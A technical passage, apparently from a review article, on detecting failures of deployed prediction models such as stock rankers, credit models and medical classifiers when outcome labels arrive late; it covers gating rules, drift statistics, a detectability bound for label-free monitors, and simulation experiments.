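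A stop-loss rule is also based on the same money it is meant to protect. The ranker's gate is based on the RankIC of up to 100 shares, while the portfolio earns its return from only 20 of them. RankIC and return can diverge, as they did in 2024, when the ungated portfolio made money despite a weak RankIC. The break-even condition still holds in money when this happens, but the operator can't tell from RankIC whether closing the gate improved the return.

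Finally, failures of trading and lending models may end for different reasons. A fall in price can lead to a rebound if forced selling pushed the price too low, as happened to many quantitative equity funds in August 2007. A lending model has no similar reason to recover after a month of defaults. If it failed because rents rose, the lender may have to retrain it, and closing the gate until then avoids more losses than the example suggests. Brief failures are therefore a greater danger to gates on trading models than to those on credit models, even though credit labels take far longer to arrive.

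### Choosing a threshold and half-life

The table shows the break-even condition for several versions of the gate, again without noise. The last row is for a gate that reads matured labels perfectly.

| Gate | Closes in a lasting failure | Good days missed after a 20-day failure | Shortest severe failure for which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life 30, threshold 0 | Day 42 | None | 74 days |
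| Half-life 30, threshold 0.03 | Day 32 | 29 | 80 days |
| Half-life 10, threshold 0.03 | Day 24 | 34 | 49 days |
| Half-life 60, threshold 0.03 | Day 43 | None | 122 days |
| Closes on first bad label, reopens on first good one | Day 21 | 20 | 33 days |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.03 closes the gate ten days sooner but also makes it reopen later. In this example the second effect is larger, so a failure must last slightly longer before the stricter gate is worthwhile. But the stricter gate also responds to milder failures, such as a RankIC that settles at 0.010, although closing for those is worthwhile only if trading costs are high enough.

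A shorter half-life speeds up both closing and reopening, so the 10-day version needs only 49 days. It still does more harm than the 30-day version after a 20-day failure, because the same bad labels push its average much lower. It also reacts more to noise, and the table leaves out the good days lost to each false alarm. A 60-day half-life does not react to the brief failure, but a severe failure must last almost six months to justify using it.

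An operator whose gate ignores brief failures still takes the losses they cause. In April 2026, after a broad tariff announcement, one week's RankIC for a later version of Sanderink's model was −0.604. The gate stayed open because its value never fell below 0.247, and the closing threshold was 0.2. A separate rule, based on weekly results and changes in the inputs, cut positions to about 15 per cent of their normal size. Sanderink presents this single episode as an illustration, not as statistical evidence.

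### Rules for reopening

Much of the harm in the example comes from using the same slow average to decide when to close the gate and when to reopen it. An operator can set a separate rule for each decision.

Gates are commonly set to reopen at a higher level than the one at which they close. This gap, called hysteresis, stops the gate from switching on and off when the average hovers near the threshold, but it also delays reopening. If the example gate closes at 0.03 and reopens at 0.05, it stays closed for 57 days instead of 29 after the 20-day failure. In Sanderink's tests, a hysteresis rule that combined the average with a drift signal cut false alarms from 11.2 to 5.8 per cent, but rules of this kind gave no earlier warning.

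Smoothing and hysteresis both limit switching, so an operator who uses hysteresis may need less smoothing. *Optimal two-parameter portfolio management strategy with transaction costs* (Ma and Smith, 2024) studies a strategy that switches between buying and short-selling one asset. It finds that, with a suitable gap, removing all autocorrelation from the signal is locally optimal, whereas smoothing adds autocorrelation. The model has no label delay, but the result is a reason to try a shorter half-life with a wider gap.

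The alternative is to reopen the gate faster. If the example gate closes as before but reopens when the mean of the last five matured RankICs reaches 0.03, it reopens on day 44, after 12 closed days. A failure then has to last only 46 days for the gate to give a net benefit. The operator must also restart the slow average when the gate reopens, or the gate will close again at once.

The gate could reopen in the middle of a failure. Because the labels overlap, the mean of five consecutive results is almost as noisy as a single result. With the ranker's usual noise, this mean would reach 0.03 by chance on about a fifth of days during the severe failure. Requiring good results to last for several weeks would prevent most of these mistaken reopenings but lengthen the wait again.

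Kaminski and Lo's rule also treats exit and re-entry differently. It sells based on the cumulative return over several periods but buys back after one good period, partly to counter investors' reluctance to return to an investment that has lost them money. In their tests, the exit threshold affected the results more than the re-entry threshold.

The best combination of exit and re-entry speeds depends on the failures the operator expects. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarises tests of stop-loss rules that used either 3 or 12 months of past returns for each decision. Fast exit with fast re-entry worked best during several brief corrections, while fast exit with slow re-entry worked best in a falling or sideways market. When labels arrive late, neither decision can be truly fast. Any reopening rule that relies on matured labels misses at least τ good days after a full recovery.

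### Partial shutdown

A gate can reduce positions instead of closing completely. Halving positions halves both the losses the gate avoids and the gains it gives up, so the break-even condition is unchanged.

The case for partial changes is stronger when trading is expensive. *Liquidity Regimes and Optimal Dynamic Asset Allocation* (Collin-Dufresne, Daniel and Saǧlam, 2018) shows that when returns, volatility and trading costs all switch between regimes, the best policy is to trade only part of the way towards a target portfolio each time. A full shutdown and restart incurs the trading cost on the whole portfolio twice.

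Scaling positions continuously with past accuracy can give up more profit after a brief failure than closing the gate completely. Suppose the operator multiplies positions by the EWMA divided by its healthy level of 0.072, so an average of 0.036 means half-size positions. Each bad label lowers the average by a total of 0.184, spread over all the days that follow. After the 20-day failure, the strategy gives up 20 × 0.184 = 3.68 in profit, compared with 2.09 for the gate that closes completely at 0.03. Positions never reach zero, but they stay below full size for months. In Sanderink's replay, continuous scaling also does worse than full closure from 2024 on.

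### A loss limit as a backstop

Because labels arrive late, a gate needs a second safeguard against sudden failures. Sanderink suggests a circuit breaker that stops trading when the portfolio has fallen too far from its peak. Market prices show such losses every day, so the circuit breaker can act during a 20-day failure, before the first label has matured. Research Affiliates, an asset manager, applies stop-losses to both single positions and whole quantitative strategies.

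A loss limit is a stop-loss rule, so by Kaminski and Lo's analysis it lowers the expected return unless losses persist. It is meant to limit the worst loss. Dai (2021), in a thesis on US shares, found that stop-loss rules had lower average returns than an optimised benchmark but reduced overall and downside risk, especially in falling markets. An operator who could not survive a large loss may accept a lower average return to reduce that risk.

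Setting the limit involves the same trade-off as setting the gate's threshold. A tight limit shuts down the strategy during ordinary bad spells, and a loose one lets most of a brief failure happen. A limit also works only if losses become visible quickly. A lender has no daily price for most of its loans, so a limit on realised defaults would trigger nearly as late as the gate.

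## What theory says about signals that need no outcomes

A model's inputs and scores are available immediately, even to a lender that waits years for its labels. A monitor that could detect a failure from inputs and scores alone would avoid the label delay. This is possible for only some failures.

### Which changes show in the inputs

Zliobaite (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, asked when a change is detectable if labels arrive late. Gomes and colleagues summarise the answer in a grid:

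| | Outcomes depend on inputs in a new way | Outcomes depend on inputs as before |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution has changed | Important and observable | Observable |
| Input distribution is the same | Important and unobservable | No drift |

A change is "important" if it affects which decisions are right. The lender whose applicants face higher rents is in the lower left cell, because the application forms look the same as before. The lender that starts advertising to students is in the upper right cell.

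Even in the top row, a lender without outcomes can observe only that the inputs have moved. It can see from its forms that more applicants have short credit histories, but not whether such applicants have also begun to default more often. An input monitor therefore misses the lower left cell and doesn't distinguish between the two upper cells.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes fraudsters who try to avoid detection before outcomes arrive by changing their methods while keeping the statistical profile of honest payments.

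### The detectability bound

The grid treats movement in the inputs as all or nothing. Sanderink covers the cases in between, starting from an error predictor, a second model that uses a share's inputs to estimate how far the ranker will misplace that share. An operator might average the estimates over all shares and close the gate when the average is high. Sanderink's theorem sets a limit on how well any such rule can work.

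The limit depends on δ, the total variation distance between the inputs on healthy days and the inputs on failing days. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two conditions give to any one event. It is 0 if the inputs have the same distribution in both conditions and 1 if they never overlap. The theorem measures a monitor by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failing days it flags and the share of healthy days it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. For any monitor that uses only the error predictor's scores,

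balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + δ).

The proof has two steps:

1. Le Cam's lemma gives the best possible result for a given set of scores. If a monitor flags a share h of failing days and a share f of healthy days, its balanced accuracy is ½(1 + h − f). The difference h − f compares the probability of one event, an alarm, in the two conditions. It therefore can't exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions of scores. A monitor that flags exactly those scores that are more likely on failing days reaches this limit.
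2. The data-processing inequality shows that the scores can't differ more than the inputs do. The error predictor is a fixed function of the inputs, so any event defined by scores, such as an average above 0.3, is also an event defined by inputs. The distance δ already takes that event into account. A calculation can lose a difference between the two conditions, but it can't create one.

The proof does not assume that the error predictor is accurate or that the shares are independent, and it also applies to any other quantity computed from inputs. Sanderink calls the δ = 0 case "folklore" among drift researchers. The paper's own theoretical contribution is mainly to work out what the limit means for small groups of correlated predictions.

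For an example with δ = 0, suppose every share is either a recent winner or a recent loser, and the daily mix varies in the same way on healthy and failing days. On healthy days the winners go on to beat the losers, and on failing days the losers beat the winners. The model always ranks winners first, so it goes from always right to always wrong. An error predictor that gives winners an expected error of 0.1 and losers 0.2 does so on both kinds of day. Any rule that uses no outcomes and flags 30 per cent of failing days therefore also flags 30 per cent of healthy ones, and its balanced accuracy is (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0.5.

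If δ is 0.1, the limit is 0.55. The share of failing days that a monitor flags can then exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 10 percentage points, so a monitor that flags 5 per cent of healthy days flags at most 15 per cent of failing ones. If healthy periods average 250 trading days and failures 20, as in the previous section, at most about 19 per cent of the flagged days are failing days, half the share needed to justify closing the gate for the severe failure. The highest possible AUROC is ½ + δ − δ²/2, or 0.595.

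A monitor can do better than in this example if the movement is concentrated in a few days. If the inputs on a tenth of failing days take values that never occur on healthy days, a monitor can flag those days without any false alarms, but it still misses the other nine tenths.

### Pooling many predictions

Averaging usually reduces noise, so many weak warnings might seem to add up to a strong one. Sanderink shows why this fails for shares. If N scores each have variance σ² and their average correlation is ρ, the variance of their mean is

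σ² × (1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ).

The mean of 100 independent scores has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single score. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.2, the proportion rises to 46 per cent, which makes the mean about as precise as that of five independent scores. Increasing the number of correlated scores to 10,000 reduces the proportion only to 45 per cent.

The signal is also limited, because the average score can differ between healthy and failing days by at most B × η, where B is the largest possible score and η is the largest shift in any single share's input distribution. In strict concept shift, η is zero, so there is no signal for pooling to strengthen. When η is small and the shares are correlated, the signal is weak and adding shares can't remove all the noise.

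Pooling works when the inputs change, the predictions are nearly independent, and the predicted errors are right on average in each condition, apart from a constant. Sanderink's test on an image classifier was consistent with this, since pooling succeeded when the images changed and failed when only their labels did.

The distance δ applies to the joint distribution of all of a day's inputs, which can change even if the distribution of each share's inputs does not. In a crisis, for example, shares tend to rise and fall together, so the returns of different shares might become unusually alike on any one day while each share's past returns keep their usual distribution over time. A measure of the spread between shares' returns could detect this change, and the theorem does not rule out such detection.

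### Watching for longer

A CUSUM can add up small changes in the inputs over many days, but Sanderink points out that such monitors have the same limit, with δ now measuring how far the whole sequence of inputs has moved. If the sequence has the same distribution in both conditions, waiting longer does not help, because each day supplies D = 0 nats of evidence and the expected wait in Lorden's formula is infinite.

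Waiting helps if the inputs move a little. When δ is 0.1 on each day and the days are independent, δ over 20 days can be as high as 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88, which raises the limit on balanced accuracy to 0.94. But inputs such as volatility change slowly, so 20 days of data contain much less evidence than 20 independent days would. The stock ranker's first labels from the failure are also arriving after 20 days.

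The bound describes long-run performance, so a useless monitor can still look good in a short test. The stock record from 2024 on contains about 14 independent observations. If seven were good and seven bad, the AUROC of an uninformative signal would have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a result of 0.65 would be weak evidence that the signal works.

### Drift statistics and harmless drift

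The simplest label-free monitors are drift statistics such as the Population Stability Index, which adds up, over all bands of values,

(a − e) × ln(a/e),

where e is the band's share in the reference period and a is its share now. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic needs no bands. It is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, meaning the shares of values at or below each level. Sanderink's health index uses the first for inputs and the second for scores, and also looks for sudden jumps in rank correlation.

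These monitors can raise an alarm when the data have changed but the model's accuracy has not. Suppose a fraud model is right about 95 per cent of the time for both shop and online payments, and the online share rises from 30 to 60 per cent. The index is 0.3 × ln(2) + (−0.3) × ln(0.4/0.7), or 0.38, well above the usual threshold of 0.2, but the model is still right about 95 per cent of the time. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that such alarms lead to unnecessary retraining and make staff trust the monitor less.

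Sample size also matters. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm at a gap of about 0.19 when both samples contain 100 values, but at only 0.019 when they contain 10,000. A bank with many payments will therefore get alarms for tiny changes. The stability index, with its threshold fixed at 0.2, can instead give false alarms when samples are small. With ten bands and 100 values in each sample, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18.

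The choice of what to monitor can also hide a change. Sanderink's ranker converts its inputs to percentile ranks within each day. Without ties, these ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 100 whatever the market does, so a monitor that checks one ranked input at a time can't detect a change. The monitor has to use the raw values or the relations between inputs.

Low drift statistics are reassuring only if the relationship between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in that case, the model's error rate can't rise by more than the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions. Under concept shift, when the relationship does change, the error rate can rise from 0 to 100 per cent while that distance stays at zero.

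### Accuracy estimated from confidence

Many classifiers give a probability with each prediction, which operators can use to estimate accuracy. If a model makes four predictions with confidence of 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent, it should get three of them right on average, so its estimated accuracy is 75 per cent. Confidence-Based Performance Estimation, a method from the open-source tool NannyML, extends this to other measures, such as the share of frauds that a model catches. Unlike a drift statistic, it estimates the measure the operator cares about, and it can stay steady when the inputs change without harming performance.

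The method needs the model's confidence to match its accuracy, which is called calibration, and a match on average is not enough. Suppose a lender's model is 80 per cent confident about every applicant, but is right for 90 per cent of existing customers and 70 per cent of new ones. With equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated. If new customers rise to 80 per cent of applicants, the true accuracy falls to 74 per cent while the estimate stays at 80. For the estimate to remain accurate under covariate shift, the confidence has to match the accuracy for each kind of applicant.

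Concept shift can make even such a model overconfident. When rents rise, the confidence scores of the lender's model stay the same, so the estimate does not change as defaults increase. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* calls this a circularity, because the method becomes unreliable when monitoring is most needed. Recalibrating the model requires recent labels, which the operator lacks.

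Sanderink's error predictor relies on a similar assumption. It learns from past errors which inputs are difficult, so its estimates hold only while each input's difficulty stays the same.

### Disagreement between models

Two models trained on the same data tend to agree on familiar cases, because the training data constrain their predictions there. On unfamiliar cases both have to extrapolate, and they may do so differently. Growing disagreement therefore suggests that the inputs have shifted beyond what the training data covered. The disagreement term in Sanderink's health index works this way. Gomes and colleagues describe a variant in which a "student" model learns to copy the main model's predictions, and a rise in copying errors triggers an alarm.

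Disagreement between models can reveal errors only if the models make different mistakes. If both have learned that recent winners keep winning, they will agree on a wrong ranking when the pattern reverses. Disagreement between fixed models depends only on their inputs, so the bound applies to it too.

However, disagreement between the models can stay low during some harmless drift that would set off a drift statistic. If online payments become more common but both models are accurate on them, the models will still agree.

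### D3M

Nguyen and colleagues turn disagreement into a formal test called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, or D3M. It asks whether some other model that fits the old data well would give very different answers on the new data. It works in three stages:

1. *Train.* A neural network learns the task, but its last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The network's official prediction is based on the average over this range.
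2. *Calibrate.* The monitor takes a random batch of familiar inputs that were not used in training and draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from the ranges. It records how often each set differs from the official predictions and keeps the highest disagreement rate. Repeating this with 1,000 batches shows how high the figure normally goes.
3. *Deploy.* The monitor calculates the same figure for a batch of new inputs, without labels. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, it raises an alarm if the figure is in the top tenth of the calibration results.

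The monitor doesn't need the training data after calibration, which is useful for hospitals that can't keep patient records on every device. It also doesn't retrain anything while in use, unlike Detectron, an earlier disagreement method.

#### What the guarantee covers

The theory covers yes-or-no predictions and assumes that the true rule linking inputs to outcomes has not changed, so it excludes concept shift. Under these conditions, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows.

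The number of new inputs needed to detect a harmful shift is roughly proportional to 1/(ξ − 2ε)². Here ξ is the largest increase, from old data to new, in any well-fitting alternative model's disagreement with the deployed model, and ε is the deployed model's error rate on old data. Doubling ξ − 2ε cuts the required number to about a quarter. For the same ξ, detection therefore takes fewer inputs when the deployed model is more accurate on old data.

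The guarantee doesn't cover every case, even without concept shift. An alternative model may disagree with the base model more on the new data than on the old, while the highest disagreement among all the alternatives stays the same or falls. D3M compares only the highest figures, so in that case its detection rate is about as low as its false-alarm rate, and more inputs don't raise it. Nguyen and colleagues recommend training a better base model, which leaves fewer alternatives that fit the old data.

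The promise of few false alarms is also limited, because in the theory a shift counts as harmful if a well-fitting alternative model disagrees more with the deployed model on the new data, even if the deployed model is right there. For very flexible models, most shifts meet this definition. Nguyen and colleagues show that it matches a real loss of accuracy only when disagreement rises enough relative to how far the inputs have moved.

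The theorems describe an ideal version that searches all models that fit the old data well. The working version samples alternatives from the last layer, and some of these may fit the old data poorly, so its performance has to be tested.

#### Test results

Nguyen and colleagues used three public data sets in which models are known to lose accuracy. In the heart disease data, the model was trained on patients in Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of everyday photographs collected to resemble an older set as closely as possible. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph node tissue, and the test images come from a different hospital than the training images. The table gives the share of batches in which D3M detected the loss of accuracy.

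| Inputs per batch | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Tests based on disagreement had their clearest advantage on the photographs. With 50 inputs, D3M detected the loss of accuracy in 74 per cent of batches and Detectron in 83 per cent, while several tests for a change in the inputs detected it in 12 per cent or fewer. On the heart disease data, however, a simple classifier trained to tell new patients from old ones detected the loss in 98 per cent of batches with 50 inputs, compared with 69 per cent for D3M.

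D3M's results also varied widely between runs. With 20 heart patients, the average detection rate was 25 per cent and the standard deviation was 28 percentage points. The averages include only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10 per cent on familiar data, and Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings partly for their high detection rates. An operator can check the false-alarm rate before deployment, but can't tune the settings to a failure that hasn't happened yet. Detection rates in practice may therefore be lower than those in the table.

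A larger test used GEMINI, a collection of records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on earlier patients kept almost all its accuracy from 2018 to 2021, and D3M raised few alarms. Nguyen and colleagues report that several measures of distance between distributions often raised alarms over the same period. In another test, a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was given data with a growing share of patients over 85. Its accuracy fell, and D3M's detection rate rose with the share of older patients.

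This test could save a lot of time. The GEMINI data contain about 18,000 patients from the first half of 2018, or 100 a day, so the test's batches of 200 would fill in two days, while the labels take 14 days to arrive. But Nguyen and colleagues allowed false alarms in 5 per cent of batches, or one every 40 days at this pace. Limiting them to one in 1,000 days, as in the earlier calculations for the stock ranker, would require a rate of 0.2 per cent. Only two of the 1,000 calibration results would then lie above the threshold, which is too few to set it reliably.

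The inputs changed in all these tests, so none of them contained strict concept shift. If a new virus made patients with the same records more likely to die, D3M would have nothing to detect.

### Signals that contain outcome information

The bound does not apply to a monitor that uses outcomes. Sanderink concludes that a monitor that can draw only on inputs and outcomes must use outcomes to guarantee any power against strict concept shift. These outcomes can be matured labels, early fraud complaints, returns over the first few days of a forecast, or labels that the operator pays to get quickly for a small random sample of cases.

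Outcome information can also enter indirectly. Sanderink retrains the error predictor every month on matured results, so a failure can eventually change the predictor's scores even if the inputs stay the same. But the scores can change this way only after the full label delay and the wait for the next retraining.

Another possibility, which Sanderink's conclusion leaves open, is to use information from outside the model. A lender that monitors a rent index can detect a rise in rents that its application forms don't show, but it still needs outcomes to learn how many more borrowers will default.

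A monitor needs outcomes, but early outcomes may contain too little information to be useful. In the earlier calculation for the stock ranker's severe failure, which assumed independent daily results, labels took 20 trading days to arrive and the monitor then needed 14 days of results, so the alarm came after 34 days. Suppose that a RankIC based on 5-day returns is equally noisy but falls only half as far. Each result then supplies a quarter of the evidence, so the monitor needs about 56 results instead of 14. Every result arrives 15 days sooner, but the alarm comes after 61 trading days instead of 34.

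On these assumptions, the early RankIC detects a failure sooner than the full labels only if it shows at least 70 per cent of the fall in the severe failure and 90 per cent in the mild one. The threshold is higher for the mild failure because most of the delay there comes from gathering evidence, so starting 15 days earlier saves a smaller share of the total.

Accounting for overlap between returns makes early outcomes more attractive. If each return period counts as one independent result, the 5-day returns provide four results for every one from the 20-day returns. This would roughly make up for a fall half as large, and the early monitor would keep most of its 15-day lead.

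## Controlled experiments with delayed labels and simulated shifts

In controlled experiments, researchers set both the failure and the label delay, so they can check whether real monitoring software behaves as the theory predicts and how it handles complications the theory leaves out.

### The alarm moves by the length of the delay

In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested a monitor on artificial streams of 20,000 samples. In some streams, the rule linking inputs to outcomes changed at sample 10,000. In others, only the inputs changed, or nothing did. Oda ran ten versions of each stream with different random numbers.

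The monitor compares recent samples with a reference window from an earlier period. It trains two classifiers to guess which window a sample came from. The input classifier sees only the inputs, so it can succeed only if the inputs have changed. The full classifier also sees the outcomes. If it does better than the input classifier, the outcomes must depend on the inputs in a new way. In symbols, with Z for the window, X for the inputs and Y for the outcome,

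I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X),

where I is the information that one quantity gives about another. I(Z; X) measures covariate shift. I(Z; Y | X) measures concept shift, and it stays at zero if the relationship has not changed, however far the inputs have moved.

With instant labels, the monitor detected concept shift after 1,300 samples. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 samples, detection took 2,300 samples, and with a delay of 2,000 it took 3,300. The time to detect covariate shift did not change, because the input classifier needs no labels.

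This agrees with the theoretical result that a fixed label delay adds to the detection time once. A simulation could hardly produce a different result, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended. Oda reports the test in one sentence and doesn't name the stream or give the spread between versions.

The 1,300-sample delay that remains even with instant labels depends on the monitor. Oda also tested WATCH, an existing monitor that tracks how unusual each new case is for the model. On streams where one rule replaced another, WATCH raised the alarm within 34 to 51 samples. But with its threshold set to avoid false alarms, it missed three of five milder changes and still raised alarms on two of five fresh streams in which nothing had changed.

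### A month-long delay in a five-week simulation

The failure in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* develops more slowly. A classifier uses a survey of technology workers to predict who has sought treatment for a mental health condition. It relies heavily on whether they say their mental health interferes with their work. The researchers built a statistical model of the survey that can generate new respondents. They can weaken one relationship in this model without changing the inputs.

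In the simulated scenario, workers with mental health problems increasingly treat themselves instead of seeking help. The link between interference and treatment weakens by half over 20 steps of about 1.7 days each. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, falls from 0.78 to below 0.70. The alarm goes off when precision is more than 5 percentage points below its starting value.

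| Label delay | Delay in steps | Delay ÷ length of shift | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Step 6 (day 10) |
| One week | 4 | 0.2 | Step 10 (day 17) |
| One month | 18 | 0.9 | None by step 20; due at step 24 (day 40) |
| One year | 219 | 11 | None by step 20; due at step 225 (day 375) |

When labels arrived a month late, the alarm never fired, but only because the simulation ended at step 20. With instant labels, the alarm fired at step 6, so with the delay it would have fired at step 24. The delay still matters, because the classifier would have run for 40 days after the shift began before the alarm fired, instead of 10.

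Even the alarm at step 6 may be partly due to chance. Precision fell to 0.683 at that step, recovered to about 0.75 for the next three steps, and stayed low enough to trigger an alarm only from step 10. Each step contains about 280 positive predictions, so chance alone would trigger an alarm on roughly 8 per cent of steps even if the classifier had not changed. If the operator waits for a lasting fall, each alarm in the table comes four steps later.

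### Delay compared with the length of the shift

Awad and Sengar set the label delay as a multiple of the length of the shift. In their artificial streams with gradual change, a new relationship replaces the old one over 10,000 samples, so their ratios of 0.25, 1 and 2 correspond to delays of 2,500, 10,000 and 20,000 samples. The first label from the transition arrives a quarter of the way through it at a ratio of 0.25, and 10,000 samples after it ends at a ratio of 2.

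They measured how well 15 classifiers performed, not how quickly a monitor detected the change. One remedy they tested was to repeat a prediction while its label was pending, using a model that had since learned from other labels. This recovered performance lost to the delay on changing streams and made no difference on stable ones. Repeating a prediction would help an operator only if the decision based on it could still be revised, which isn't the case for a lender that has already made the loan.

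The ratio is hard to use outside the laboratory because it requires knowing how long the shift lasted. For their real data sets, Awad and Sengar had to express the delay as a share of the whole stream instead.

Their ratio also describes the transition, while a gate depends on how long the failure lasts. A sudden change can cause a permanent failure, and a slow one may reverse before the alarm. Sadeghian and colleagues come closer to testing brief failures, with a system that retrains a failing model and tries out the new one before relying on it. The system has to wait for labels three times:

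1. To train the new model, it waits τ + 1,890 samples.
2. To test the new model on a fifth of the cases, it waits another τ + 1,500.
3. To test it on all cases, it waits another τ + 600.

A full response therefore includes the label delay τ three times, although the detection time includes it only once. The response takes 3τ + 3,990 samples, or 6,390 with their usual delay of 800, provided that detecting the change takes no longer than step 1.

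In one of their streams, made from weather records, the simulated shift reverses every 2,253 samples. The labels arrive within that time, but the full response takes almost three times as long. In 25 of 30 runs, the system did slightly worse than if it had never responded. A simpler rule, which retrains when a detector fires and uses the new model immediately, made about 300 more correct predictions out of 18,159 than no response did.

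Sadeghian and colleagues could make this comparison on seven streams, including the weather one. The system beat the simpler rule on two of the three streams where the changes were far enough apart for it to finish, but was clearly behind on three of the other four. These are few cases, and one of the two wins became a loss when Sadeghian and colleagues used a different learning algorithm.

### Detection without labels, recovery with them

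Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, also combine detection with a response, but their system can raise an alarm before any labels arrive. They fed it the Camelyon17 tissue images described in the previous section, one hospital at a time. Equipment and staining differ between hospitals, so the images change at each switch.

The system is designed to keep the error rate at or below 20 per cent. If it can't confirm that the rate is within this limit, it hands cases to a fallback, such as a human reviewer, and then restores an earlier model or retrains. Recovery is complete when the error rate on the cases the model still handles is back within the limit.

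| Label delay (steps) | First alarm (steps after the switch) | Recovery (steps after the switch) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 54 |
| 25 | 20 | 58 |
| 50 | 20 | 62 |
| 100 | 21 | 78 |

The alarm's timing hardly changes because the system relies mostly on signals that need no labels. It checks whether the model's representations of the images have shifted and whether the model's confidence has dropped. Only one signal, a comparison of confidence with accuracy, has to wait for labels.

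Confirming that the model is safe does require labels. The system obtains the labels of n randomly chosen recent cases, calculates their error rate and adds a safety margin of

√(ln(π²n²/(6δ)) / (2n)),

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, here 0.05. The model may work alone only if the total is at most 0.20. Lamaakal and colleagues attribute the slower recovery to this check, because late labels keep the system in its cautious mode for longer.

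That explanation can't be complete, because with a label delay of 100 steps, the system recovers after 78 steps, before any labels for the new hospital's images arrive. Something else must have lowered the error rate, perhaps handing over difficult images or adapting the model to unlabelled ones.

The system requests at most 64 labels at a time, which gives a safety margin of about 0.30, so even a sample without errors would fail the test. It needs at least 173 labels, all confirming the model's predictions, to pass, so it would have to pool several requests before it could let the model work alone.

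The reported costs are also inconsistent. Adapting the model costs one unit per step, but a method that adapts at every step has a total cost of 58 on a stream thousands of steps long. The recovery times are therefore weak evidence of how much harm a given delay causes.

The experiment suggests that early detection achieves little without a response. A version that only raised alarms detected the change after 22 steps, almost as early as the full system, but took 210 steps to recover. The number of labels mattered as well as their delay. Cutting it from 3,000 to 1,000 lengthened recovery from 62 steps to 86, though the first alarm still came after 20 steps.

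Lamaakal and colleagues varied the delay only on Camelyon17, where the images change. Under strict concept shift, the signals that kept the alarm early would not respond. Comparing confidence with accuracy could still detect the shift, but only after the label delay.

### When shorter delays gave worse results

In one experiment by Sadeghian and colleagues, getting labels sooner sometimes made results worse. They reran the retraining system described above with label delays shorter than its usual 800 samples. They scored it by the number of correct predictions minus small penalties for retraining, alerts and returning to an old model. The table shows the average change in score per stream.

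| New label delay | Four streams from electricity, weather and airline data | Two streams of insect sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| 200 samples | +2,447 | −5,102 (could be chance) |
| 0 | +1,796 | −21,179 |

The loss of 21,179 is large, at about 5 per cent of all predictions on the insect streams. The figure is an average of two streams, so it does not show whether both got worse.

Sadeghian and colleagues describe the effect of delay as a property of the stream. Their design suggests more specific causes, one of which is that changing the delay also changes when the system trains and tests a new model. One of the insect streams changes continuously, so a new model tested a few thousand samples earlier faces different conditions, which may change whether it passes.

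Small differences in timing can then grow, because each retraining changes the errors the detector receives next. In a comparison of two other retraining rules on airline data, both behaved identically until one postponed its 28th retraining by 210 samples. After that, its detector fired 38 times, and the other rule's detector fired 15 times.

The settings may also have suited the longer delay. The system needs labels for 70 per cent of its training window before it retrains, so with a delay of 800 samples the window must hold at least 2,667 samples (800/0.3). Sadeghian and colleagues used 2,700 and kept that window when they shortened the delay, although a system designed for instant labels could use a much smaller one.

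The ten runs per stream are weaker evidence against chance than they seem, because they all replay the same data and can't show what would happen with a different history. They differ only in which cases the new model handles during its first test. In the main experiment, this alone gave the scores on one insect stream a standard deviation of 14,687.

Path dependence seems the most likely explanation, since even on the four streams that benefited, a delay of 200 gave a higher score than no delay. These results do not suggest that late labels are useful in themselves. A gate that only switches a fixed stock ranker on and off largely avoids the problem, because closing the gate does not change the model or the labels that arrive later.

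### Fast signals under visible and invisible shifts

An experimenter can change the inputs and the outcomes separately, which is the cleanest way to test monitors that don't wait for labels.

Sanderink ran this kind of experiment with an image classifier and the pooled error estimates described in the previous section. When the images were visibly corrupted, the pooled signal separated bad conditions from good ones with an AUROC of 0.955. When the images stayed the same and only their correct labels changed, the AUROC was 0.500, as the detectability bound requires. The second result is a check that no information about the outcomes leaked into the signal.

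| Test | Inputs change visibly | Only the link to outcomes changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sanderink's pooled error estimates | AUROC 0.955 | AUROC 0.500 |
| Classifier that sees only inputs, in Oda | Detected after 1,000 samples | Missed every change |
| Input monitors in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* | Not tested | No reliable alarm |
| Mostly label-free alarm in Lamaakal and colleagues | First alarm after 20 or 21 steps | Not reported separately |

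The mental health simulation shows how a useless monitor can seem to work. One of its monitors raises an alert if the distribution of any of the 22 inputs has moved by more than a fixed limit. It raised alerts at 14 of the 21 points tested, although the experiment left the input distributions unchanged. The alerts came from sampling noise, which is more likely to push at least one input past the limit when 22 are checked. The first alert came at step 2, so anyone who counted it as a detection would conclude that the monitor had detected the change four steps earlier than monitoring with instant labels.

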